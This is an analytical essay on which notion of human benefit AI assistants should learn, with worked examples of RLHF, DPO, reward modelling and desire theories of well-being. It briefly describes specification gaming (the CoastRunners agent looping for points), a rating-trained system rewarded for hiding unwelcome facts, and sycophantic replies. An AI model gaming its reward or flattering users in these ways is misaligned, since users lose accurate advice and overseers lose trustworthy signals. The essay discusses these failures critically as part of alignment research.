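# Wants, collective wants, good or market price: which notion of human benefit AI systems should learn

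## Four accounts of what benefits a person

Companies that build AI assistants say they want their systems to benefit the people who use them. Training a system to do that requires some view of what benefit is, even if nobody writes it down. Philosophers and economists have defended several conflicting views. On one view, a person benefits when she gets what she wants. On another, things such as health and friendship are good for her whether she wants them or not. Economists often measure a benefit by the money people would give up for it. When a decision affects many people, there is also a long tradition of asking what they want as a group. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human aims or values, have borrowed from all of these traditions.

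The question matters in practice because of how assistants learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce replies that score well on a prediction of human approval. That approval usually comes from someone who has only just read the reply. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that this practice assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them, and society, over time. Researchers can test part of that assumption, but only after they say what counts as benefit, and the accounts give different answers even about small things.

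### Dana's resignation letter

In an invented case, Dana, who is short of money, is angry with her manager and late one night asks an assistant to write her resignation. Reply A immediately gives her a fierce letter. Reply B also contains a letter, but opens with a warning that she will lose a bonus of 4,000 euros if she leaves before the month ends. Dana had forgotten about the bonus.

Tonight Dana prefers A and would rate it higher if the assistant asked. Next week, with the money gone, she would have preferred B. Her colleagues want a letter that blames no one. B is better for her financial security and her friendships at work. Dana would pay 1 euro for A, while a richer user in the same mood would pay 20.

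All of these facts can be true at once. The only disagreement is over which one determines which reply benefits Dana.

### Wants, the good and price

The simplest account, which philosophers call a desire theory, is that something benefits a person to the extent that it gives her what she wants. The theory relies on *preferences*, which are a person's rankings of one option above another. When economists infer a preference from a choice, they call it a *revealed preference*. If Dana sends letter A, she has revealed a preference for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry traces the current dominance of desire theories to welfare economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe a choice.

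Dana's preference, though, depends on her having forgotten the 4,000-euro bonus. The *informed wants* account corrects for this by counting what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. The standard is still her own desires. If Dana would still rather leave tonight with a fierce letter even after remembering the bonus, then on this account A is the better reply for her, and a friend who disagrees is wrong about what benefits her.

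*Collective wants* are a single ranking or decision that a group derives from its members' wants, either by a formula, such as a vote, or by discussion. Dana's colleagues would reject the fierce letter. They would accept B only if its letter is milder, which the warning alone does not guarantee. This account is a slightly awkward fit with the others, because a group's ranking may reveal very little about what is good for Dana, and philosophers dispute whether a group can have a well-being of its own. It belongs on the list because an assistant serves many people, and its developers have to set its behaviour for all of them.

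Another view is that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not merely a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes it from moral value. A donation to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the donor remains an open question. The term is neutral between theories, so desire theorists also have a theory of well-being, on which it depends entirely on what a person wants. They deny that anything could be good for Dana independently of her desires. "Objective list" theorists think some things could be, such as knowledge or friendship. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain ultimately matter, also separate benefit from wanting, since people can want things that will give them no pleasure.

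Price-based accounts measure benefit in money. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay to get something, and its appeal is that it turns very different wants into sums that can be added. But it also depends on how much money people have. The richer user's 20 euros against Dana's 1 may reflect a stronger want or only greater wealth, and the figures alone do not show which. Ignorance also distorts the sums. Tonight Dana would pay nothing for a warning that could save her 4,000 euros, because she does not know there is anything to warn her about.

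### Target and evidence

A rating, choice or price can be either the *target*, which designers mean the system to promote, or *evidence*, the data from which the system estimates its target. Much confusion in this area comes from conflating the two. A doctor who asks where it hurts treats the patient's answer as evidence about an illness. If she instead aimed to minimise complaints, she could succeed by making patients afraid to complain.

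Dana's high rating for A is nearly decisive evidence that A gives her what she wants tonight, but weak evidence that it serves her good. We can still learn something from it, perhaps that she dislikes lectures or wants the matter over with. If the target is her good, it is a mistake to train the system to maximise the rating itself. A system trained that way would be rewarded for leaving out the bonus if users rate replies lower when they contain bad news.

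Economists have long argued over the same distinction. Cost-benefit analysis, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) describe it in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, measures welfare by how well preferences are satisfied and uses willingness to pay as an indicator of those preferences. They reject preference satisfaction as a definition of welfare, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Yet they defend the practice, because preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well. An economist who uses preferences in this way needs no philosophical theory of well-being. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, still holds that satisfying a preference does not by itself contribute to welfare but can be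 evidence of it.

Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out Hausman's three conditions for counting a choice as such evidence. The person must have true beliefs about her options, she must be competent to judge what promotes her well-being, and her choice must aim at that well-being. Dana fails the first condition because she wrongly believes that she will lose nothing by leaving tonight. Her competence at that hour is doubtful. The fierce letter also appeals to her partly because it will hurt her manager, so her choice does not aim only at her own well-being. If she had been choosing between a one-page and a two-page version of the same letter, all three conditions would probably have held, and her choice would have been about as good as such evidence can be.

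Someone still has to judge whether the conditions hold, and that takes some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch replies that these platitudes would equally justify using life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy figures, and that when the measures disagree about a policy, Hausman's account gives no reason to side with people's choices. The objection applies fairly directly to assistants. A developer who calls ratings "evidence" has not yet explained why the rating Dana gives tonight should outweigh the answer she would give to a follow-up question in a week.

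Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, would use the later answer. They argue that providers should offer users the choice of at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress towards goals. They describe immediate satisfaction as an incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy. Delayed outcomes are also proxies and can mislead too, since Dana may have no regrets next week because she landed a better job by luck, or many because she slept badly.

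### Gabriel's six candidates

Better data can help an AI system estimate a target more accurately, but it cannot determine what the target should be. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, derives this from the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do or already believe is not enough to work out what one ought to do, because people could be mistaken. Even if a system learns from examples of good conduct, someone still has to decide whose conduct counts as good. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, therefore considers six candidates for what an AI system should align with, mostly for the case of one person and one system.

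| Candidate target | The system does | Nearest account of benefit | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she literally tells it to do | none | A and B both comply |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by the instruction | wants, in part | A or B, depending on what she means to achieve |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | wants | A |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | informed wants | B |
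| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for her | the good | B |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | collective wants, in part | open |

Gabriel criticises each notion in turn. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. A system that grasps intentions avoids this problem, but people can form intentions that are misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences are a poor guide because people choose things that hurt them, have preferences about how others should live, and come to want less when they have had little. Informed preferences exclude errors of fact and reasoning, but someone has to design the filter that removes those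 errors, and a well-informed person may still want to harm herself or others. Gabriel views interests more favourably. He thinks disagreement about the core elements of well-being is relatively narrow, and that a system that looks after people's interests would not assist in self-harm. But a person is not entitled to something just because it is in her interest (theft may be in her interest), and interests alone do not determine how to trade one person's claims against another's.

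He ends with values, or more exactly, principles that combine several of the earlier candidates. He holds that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse.

This list only loosely matches the accounts of benefit. Instructions are not a theory of benefit, since an AI can obey Dana without doing her good. Values cover more than benefit, because Gabriel wants them to include matters such as the intrinsic worth of the natural world. They overlap with collective wants only where a society's shared beliefs or procedures determine the principles. The list leaves out price. Gabriel distinguishes the value of things like friendship and justice from the market value of goods, and thinks that markets often misprice what matters or fail to price it.

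*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a later and much longer work, replaces the one-person case with four parties: the user, the developer, society and the AI system itself. An aligned assistant does not disproportionately favour any of them at the expense of another. On this view, both replies to Dana could go wrong in a way that the 2020 list does not make clear, for instance if the developer had tuned the assistant to please her so that she would keep her subscription. Gabriel and colleagues also warn developers against attending only to user preferences, because what a user prefers may not be good for her.

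### What alignment papers take for granted

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers to see how far the field has followed this advice to be explicit. Their paper, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, took as one starting point a critique of preference-based alignment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles. Utility maximisation, in which the system should do whatever scores highest on a numerical scale of how good outcomes are, was used explicitly or implicitly in 87%. Gabriel had noted in 2020 that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, has a natural affinity with moral theories of this maximising kind.

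Because of how Smart and colleagues chose their sample, these figures are decent evidence about the literature that grew up around RLHF but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole. They started from four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to work with preference data. Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising, because utility maximisation is part of RLHF.

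Two of the five co-authors who did the annotation read each paper. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, though the fifteen rows of their own table average about 70%. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.22 on whether a paper defines value, 0.37 on utility maximisation, 0.47 on preferences versus principles, and only 0.03 on whether a paper treats values as individual or collective. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, and a variant that adjusts for this gives 0.50, 0.69 and 0.71 for the first three questions. The findings about preferences and utility are therefore more reliable than the 79% figure, and the survey provides almost no evidence on whether the field thinks of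 values as individual or shared.

Some papers from 2026 do discuss theories of well-being. *Positive Alignment* (2026) covers hedonic theories, desire theories and "perfectionist" theories, on which a good life is the excellent exercise of human capacities. It declines to choose among them on the ground that flourishing depends on how these elements interact. Anderson and colleagues also do not commit to a single theory. This hardly matters for the warning about the bonus, since almost any of the theories would favour giving it. But a developer who declines to choose still has to decide what the assistant should do if Dana reads the warning and asks for the fierce letter anyway.

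## How human feedback becomes a training objective

A developer who trains an assistant on people's ratings without first deciding what counts as benefit makes that choice piecemeal, by deciding who rates the replies, what question the raters answer and which formula turns their answers into a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these decisions for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but researchers still start from the kind of objective it used.

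### From two replies to a score

The process starts with a prompt, and most of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data came from customers trying out earlier versions on a web page. Ouyang and colleagues point out that raters could not see where a reply would end up, and a customer might not have the end user's well-being in mind. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Anyone who trains on the prompt's text alone assumes that this background can safely be ignored.

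Next, the model writes several replies. A rater can rank only the replies she sees, so the data will contain a winner even if neither A nor B is much good for Dana. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine replies at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs (36 for nine replies). This assumes that a rater who puts A above B in a list of nine would do the same if she saw only those two. That assumption fails in a peer review example from the teaching slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, where an exceptional paper can make another paper in the same batch look mediocre.

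A rater then chooses between A and B. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had to guess what the author of each prompt wanted, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually paid for only one opinion per comparison, so for Dana's prompt the dataset would record that one contractor ranked A above B.

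That label omits several things that matter to one account of benefit or another. It does not record what happened later, so the lost 4,000 euros never enters the data. It does not show how strongly the rater preferred A, which a question about payment might at least have measured in money. It also does not record the rater's reason, so a rater who admired A's prose and a rater who hates managers produce the same label. Nobody asked Dana and her colleagues, so they have no influence on it. OpenAI's raters also scored each reply from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, but the formula for training the reward model uses only the rankings.

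The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each reply gets a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to choose one reply over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare Dana's two replies and 70 choose A. The best-fitting scores satisfy exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 70/30, so the reward gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If only one rater judges each pair, the reward model has to estimate the split from choices between similar replies to other prompts. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose labels they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by other raters. Both rates are roughly how often the raters agreed with each other.

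The gap of 0.85 reflects only how the raters split, not how much better A is for Dana. If the 70 barely cared and the other 30 were horrified by the missing warning, the gap would still be 0.85. The scores also have no meaningful zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that training should produce. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether both replies help Dana or both harm her, or whether she gains more from A than another user gains from a recipe.

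The labels are also less stable than the formula requires. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that how choices appear on a screen influences what people prefer, and that raters' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row. The method, however, treats each label as independent. Even at best, he writes, a reward model compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number.

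### How 70% becomes near-certainty

In the last step, developers train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage, because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from. The training maximises

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

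KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution by rearranging this objective. Apart from a term that the model cannot affect, it equals −β times the divergence between the model and the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

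Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of writing reply y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π* itself. For any two replies Z cancels, which leaves

odds of A over B = reference odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either reply to Dana. With β = 1, the trained model writes A seven times for every three times it writes B, which matches the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A are (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1. Dana then has about a 0.02% chance of getting B, the reply with the warning, although 30% of the raters chose it.

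The same formula gives the share of replies that would be A for other splits, again from equal starting odds:

| Raters who choose A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

These settings are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without the penalty, even a 51–49 split makes the model always give the majority's choice. They call this extreme case "preference collapse", and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats the result in its survey of the theory. Training may stop before it reaches the objective's exact optimum, so the table shows that optimum rather than the behaviour of a particular assistant.

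The starting odds also matter. If the reference model favours B by 3 to 1, then with β = 1 the trained model will still write B more often, by 9 to 7, although 70% of raters chose A. Xiao and colleagues stress that even a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly would not remove this bias. They propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimum matches the reward model's proportions. In tests on two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. They designed the measure of mismatch themselves, so the result shows that the method works as intended but does not show that it makes anyone better off.

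Whether 7 to 3 is preferable to 4,784 to 1 depends on what the raters disagree about. If they disagree about taste, such as whether a letter should be warm or formal, varied replies will suit more people. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that even if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. Dana's bonus is more like the misconception, because she will either lose it or keep it. A model that reproduced the raters' proportions would warn her three times in ten, which is hard to defend on any account of benefit. How to combine the judgments of raters who disagree about values is a harder problem, which belongs under collective wants.

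Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the solution to the penalised objective in reverse. The best model's probabilities determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, so a developer can train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that DPO takes the same pairwise data as RLHF. DPO therefore has the same omissions. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a newer variant that still builds on the same solution.

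### Inferring wants from behaviour

Raters are paid to compare replies. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older line of research, instead starts from what people do anyway and infers a reward function, a numerical scoring of outcomes that would explain their behaviour. Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature rarely mentions this research, although fitting a reward model is a closely related problem.

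Inferring people's wants from their behaviour requires an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. A single mistake would contradict a model in which people always choose what they most want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(k × expected utility). Utility here is a number for how much the person wants an outcome, and k is a "rationality parameter" (usually written β, though it is not the penalty weight). At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and as k grows she picks her best option more reliably. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so RLHF assumes that raters maximise something, with occasional random errors.

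Even this simple model is ambiguous, because choices depend only on k multiplied by the utility gap. A 70–30 split fits a gap of 0.85 with k = 1 and a gap of 8.5 with k = 0.1, so it could come from people who care a little and choose fairly carefully or from people who care a lot and choose carelessly.

A more serious difficulty is that people's mistakes are often systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several examples, including sensitivity to how a question is framed and misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities. Unlike random slips, these mistakes don't tend to cancel out over many observations. If Dana forgets her credit card bill every month, a system that allows only for random errors will become increasingly confident that she doesn't mind the late fee. Circumstances can mislead the system in the same way. In Stanford's example, a reviewer who writes 800 words looks more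 thorough than one who writes 400, but may just have less teaching to do.

Could a system learn a person's wants and her errors together, just by watching her closely enough? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. They then grant the observer perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation. It doesn't help, because for any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. Dana's choice of A has at least these two explanations:

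- A scores 1 and B scores 0, and Dana picks the reply with the higher score.
- A scores 0 and B scores 1, and Dana picks the reply with the lower score.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is, just by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that Dana wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule. Another is that she wants whatever she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, which probably takes a much longer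 program.

That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, such as how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be short. Neither caveat helps the observer in the simple reversal case, which only requires a language that can insert a minus sign with little extra code.

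Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People judge one another's wants all the time, so on this view they must already share such assumptions. Even an observer who could look inside someone's head would need them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money, or she may suspect that he has the better hand and want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. An observer could tell which from her decision procedure, but only if they already knew what each part of it referred to.

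For assistants, the important cases are more ordinary. Dana may have picked A because she cares more about a dramatic exit than about 4,000 euros, or because she forgot the money, and she would have clicked A either way. Reminding her of the money and asking again would probably show which explanation is right. But treating her second answer as the better guide is a normative assumption, and the informed wants account depends on it. RLHF makes a different normative assumption, that raters' choices are a noisy version of whatever the system should promote. This assumption is safest when a choice meets Hausman's three conditions for counting as evidence, which Dana's did not.

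### What question did the rater answer?

How far the assumption holds also depends on what raters thought they were doing. "A over B" can record quite different judgements:

| Reading of the label | Question the rater answered | What a 70–30 split suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Want | Which would you rather receive? | People want different things |
| Vote | Which should the assistant give to everyone? | A has majority support |
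| Prediction of benefit | Which will leave this user better off? | Raters disagree about the consequences, or about what counts as better off |
| Judgement against a rule | Which follows the written criteria better? | The rule is unclear, or some raters misapplied it |

The same honest rater could give Dana's replies opposite labels, because she might enjoy sending A herself but predict that B will leave Dana better off. She could also label sycophantic replies either way, since they please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

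OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations combined several of these questions. OpenAI defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and told raters that truth and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, so raters were judging replies against a rule. When replies were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to predict which was more likely to harm an end user. In borderline cases, they were told to choose the reply they would want to receive from a customer assistant. When a developer trains a single model on labels from raters who disagree, the labels also work somewhat like votes.

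OpenAI also changed the raters' priorities between training and testing. For the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so InstructGPT learned from judgments made by a different standard from the one used to evaluate it. Earlier in the project, raters had also judged whether a reply was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Raters asked to predict benefit would have a similar problem, because a stranger who sees only the prompt and the reply often lacks the information to do so.

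Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise alignment practice for confusing judgements under a particular norm with people's preferences all things considered. The InstructGPT instructions show how easily this happens. Each label that reaches the reward model records only which response won and which lost, not the criterion the labeller was asked to apply.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

The reward used in the final training step doesn't have to come from human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes DPO's restriction to preference data as its main downside. Other methods can train a model on any reward, including "verifiable" rewards that don't have to be learned from people, such as a program's check that a mathematical answer is correct. For that kind of task, the developer only has to assume that users want the right answer. A program could check that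 Dana's letter has the correct date, but it couldn't check whether she should send it.

Comparisons can also come from AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote a rubric and a language model applied it to compare replies for qualities such as harmlessness. Each label is then explicitly a judgement against a written rule. If the rubric says to warn users about financial losses, B wins even if 70% of human raters would have chosen A. This makes the account of benefit easier to inspect and debate, but somebody still has to write it, and a rubric that said "choose the reply the user would like best" would again make satisfying wants the target.

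The 2026 papers on preference optimisation show that researchers still actively use the penalised objective. They do not establish how much any commercial assistant's training depends on it, compared with rubrics or automatic checks. Lambert adds that in practice researchers study RLHF mostly as a way to improve specific skills, and not by measuring how well a model matches particular values. No automatic check covers the whole of a resignation letter, so a developer has to rely on the judgement of a rater, a rubric writer or Dana herself.

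## Benefit as getting what one wants

On the desire theory, something benefits a person to the extent that it fulfils her desires and harms her to the extent that it frustrates them. The philosopher Chris Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire is fulfilled when its object comes about, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. If Dana wants her old colleagues to think well of her after she resigns, she is better off if they do, even if she never hears from them again. If an assistant falsely assures her that they think well of her, she may feel wonderful, but her desire remains unfulfilled.

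An earlier paper, Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), states a simple version of the theory precisely enough to calculate with. It includes only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player just to hear the Pixies benefits from the music and not from the switch. Each desire has an intensity, and

well-being in a life = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

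The person must also still want the thing while she has it. Someone who longs for fame today and gets it tomorrow, when she no longer cares, gains nothing. Other desire theorists ask instead which whole life a person most wants to lead. The two versions can rank lives differently, because someone may prefer a life that contains less desire satisfaction overall.

### The case for wants

The theory is appealing partly because it allows for differences between people without ranking their tastes. A promotion may be good for one of Dana's colleagues and bad for another who wanted to spend the time with his children, and nobody has to decide which of them has the better idea of life. The theory also explains Peter Railton's principle, cited by Heathwood, that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. It is hard to believe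 that we help someone by giving her things that will never interest her. Finally, accepting the theory means deferring to each person about what to want. The economist John Harsanyi called this "preference autonomy" and made a person's own wants the ultimate test of what is good for him.

Friendship and knowledge look like counterexamples to the view that benefit is getting what one wants, since they seem good for everyone. Heathwood replies that virtually everyone wants them, which would explain why they seem so. If someone had no interest at all in friends, it is at least as plausible that friends would do him no good as that they would benefit him.

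The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, following Aristotle, objects that this view reverses the order of explanation. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire. The objection is stronger for ambitions than for appetites. Someone who came to think novels worthless might well stop wanting to write one, but people can want a cold drink on a hot day without first judging it valuable.

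### From welfare economics to assistance games

Economists took up the theory because choices are easier to observe than feelings, and they did so in stages. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he proposed to measure them in money, through people's desires. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. Hausman partly reverses that step by treating preferences as evidence of welfare. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) quotes a 1971 textbook that considers a person better off whenever he is "in a chosen position". He adds, fairly, that ease of measurement is no sign that a theory of welfare is true.

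In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls machines beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. He proposes three principles for safe AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future.

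The formal version is the *assistance game*, which Russell and three colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A human and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The machine does best by learning about these preferences as it acts, so it has a reason to watch the human, ask questions and sometimes wait.

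Suppose an assistant could send Dana's resignation tonight. It gives a 60% probability to her really wanting this, in which case sending is worth 10 to her, and a 40% probability to her not wanting it, in which case sending is worth −20. Its options are then:

- Sending now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less the cost of interrupting her, because the assistant sends the letter only if she wants it sent.

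The machine is unsure what the person wants, so it asks her. Its uncertainty also gives it a reason to let her switch it off, since her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something she doesn't want. If it were certain about her preferences, it would not have this reason.

The figure of 6 holds only if Dana's answer matches her preference. If she would say "send it" tonight whatever she prefers, asking is worth no more than sending, and the assistant should do nothing. The designers therefore need a model of how her answers relate to her wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can extract such a model from behaviour alone. The game makes the machine cautious about what Dana wants, but it is built on the assumption that giving her what she wants is the right aim.

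### Desires based on false beliefs

Dana doesn't know about her bonus, and people often want things that would hurt them. In one of Heathwood's examples, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Many philosophers think such cases refute any theory based on people's actual desires, so they appeal to informed preferences instead.

Heathwood thinks the move is unnecessary. Quenching his thirst is good in itself for the man, but it is bad for him overall because the illness will frustrate many other desires that he will actually have. The first claim is reasonable because if his life ended a few minutes after the choice, before any illness began, it would have been better for him to have drunk.

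Dana's case works the same way. If her wish to send the fierce letter tonight has an intensity of 8, and losing the bonus would frustrate desires with a combined intensity of 2 on each of the next 20 days, then sending the letter adds 8 and subtracts 40. The desire theory therefore favours reply B, which includes the warning, over reply A, which gives her only what she most wants tonight. This result doesn't depend on what an ideally informed Dana would want.

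This seems to me a good reply, but it changes what a system has to learn. Tonight's rating is no longer enough, because the system must predict how satisfied or frustrated Dana will be over the coming weeks.

### The stranger on the train

People sometimes want things that never touch their own lives. Derek Parfit, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

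One reply is to count only desires about one's own life. But Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, because a fan who badly wants her team to win surely gains something when it does. Another reply is to require that the person know her desire has come true. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats this kind of requirement as one of the most important choices for a desire theorist. It handles the case of the stranger while still counting the team's win as a benefit to the fan. But if it also applied to frustrated desires, an assistant could protect Dana from harm just by hiding bad news from her. The requirement therefore looks safer for benefits than for harms, though a theorist would have to explain the asymmetry.

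Heathwood's 2005 version also has some trouble here. It requires that Parfit still want the cure when it happens, but if he does, it counts the cure as a benefit to him.

### Choosing on principle and choosing by compulsion

Amartya Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* gives another argument against the link between choice and benefit, based on a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it also makes you feel better. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you try to stop it because you think it's wrong, you act from commitment. Commitment can involve choosing an option you believe is worse for you than another available one. An economist who defines welfare by choice can't describe such a case, because under that definition whatever a person chooses is best for her.

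An assistant could easily make this mistake. Suppose Dana covers a sick colleague's weekend shifts because she thinks she ought to. A scheduling system that infers her benefit from her choices would treat weekend work as good for her and schedule more of it.

In Heathwood's smaller example, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You claim to be full and let your friend have it. All evening you still crave the slice, but you also still prefer that your friend had it. You got what you most wanted, yet you seem to have sacrificed something. Heathwood resolves this by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so she necessarily wants to do whatever she does voluntarily. In the other sense, she wants something when she is *genuinely attracted* to it, meaning that it appeals to her and she views the prospect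 with some enthusiasm. He argues that only desires of this second kind matter to well-being. The pizza appealed to you and giving it away did not, so you acted against your own interest. If you had been delighted for your friend and would have felt guilty eating the slice, giving it away might have been best for you, which also seems right.

The same distinction helps with Parfit's addiction case. Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes extremely painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injections give no pleasure, and you will always have enough of the drug. A theory that adds up satisfied desires seems to imply that Parfit has benefited you. Parfit suggests looking instead at desires about one's life as a whole, and most people would not want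 to live as addicts. Heathwood says that an addict who takes the drug without any enthusiasm has only a behavioural desire and gains nothing from satisfying it. If the drug does appeal to the addict every morning, and really has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits. He thinks that case is more like introducing someone to a new hobby.

I find the first half of this answer more convincing than the second, because Parfit's addict didn't choose the hobby. Even so, the distinction is useful outside philosophy. Someone who opens a video app forty times a day without much pleasure has revealed a strong preference in the economist's sense, but on Heathwood's view may have gained almost nothing.

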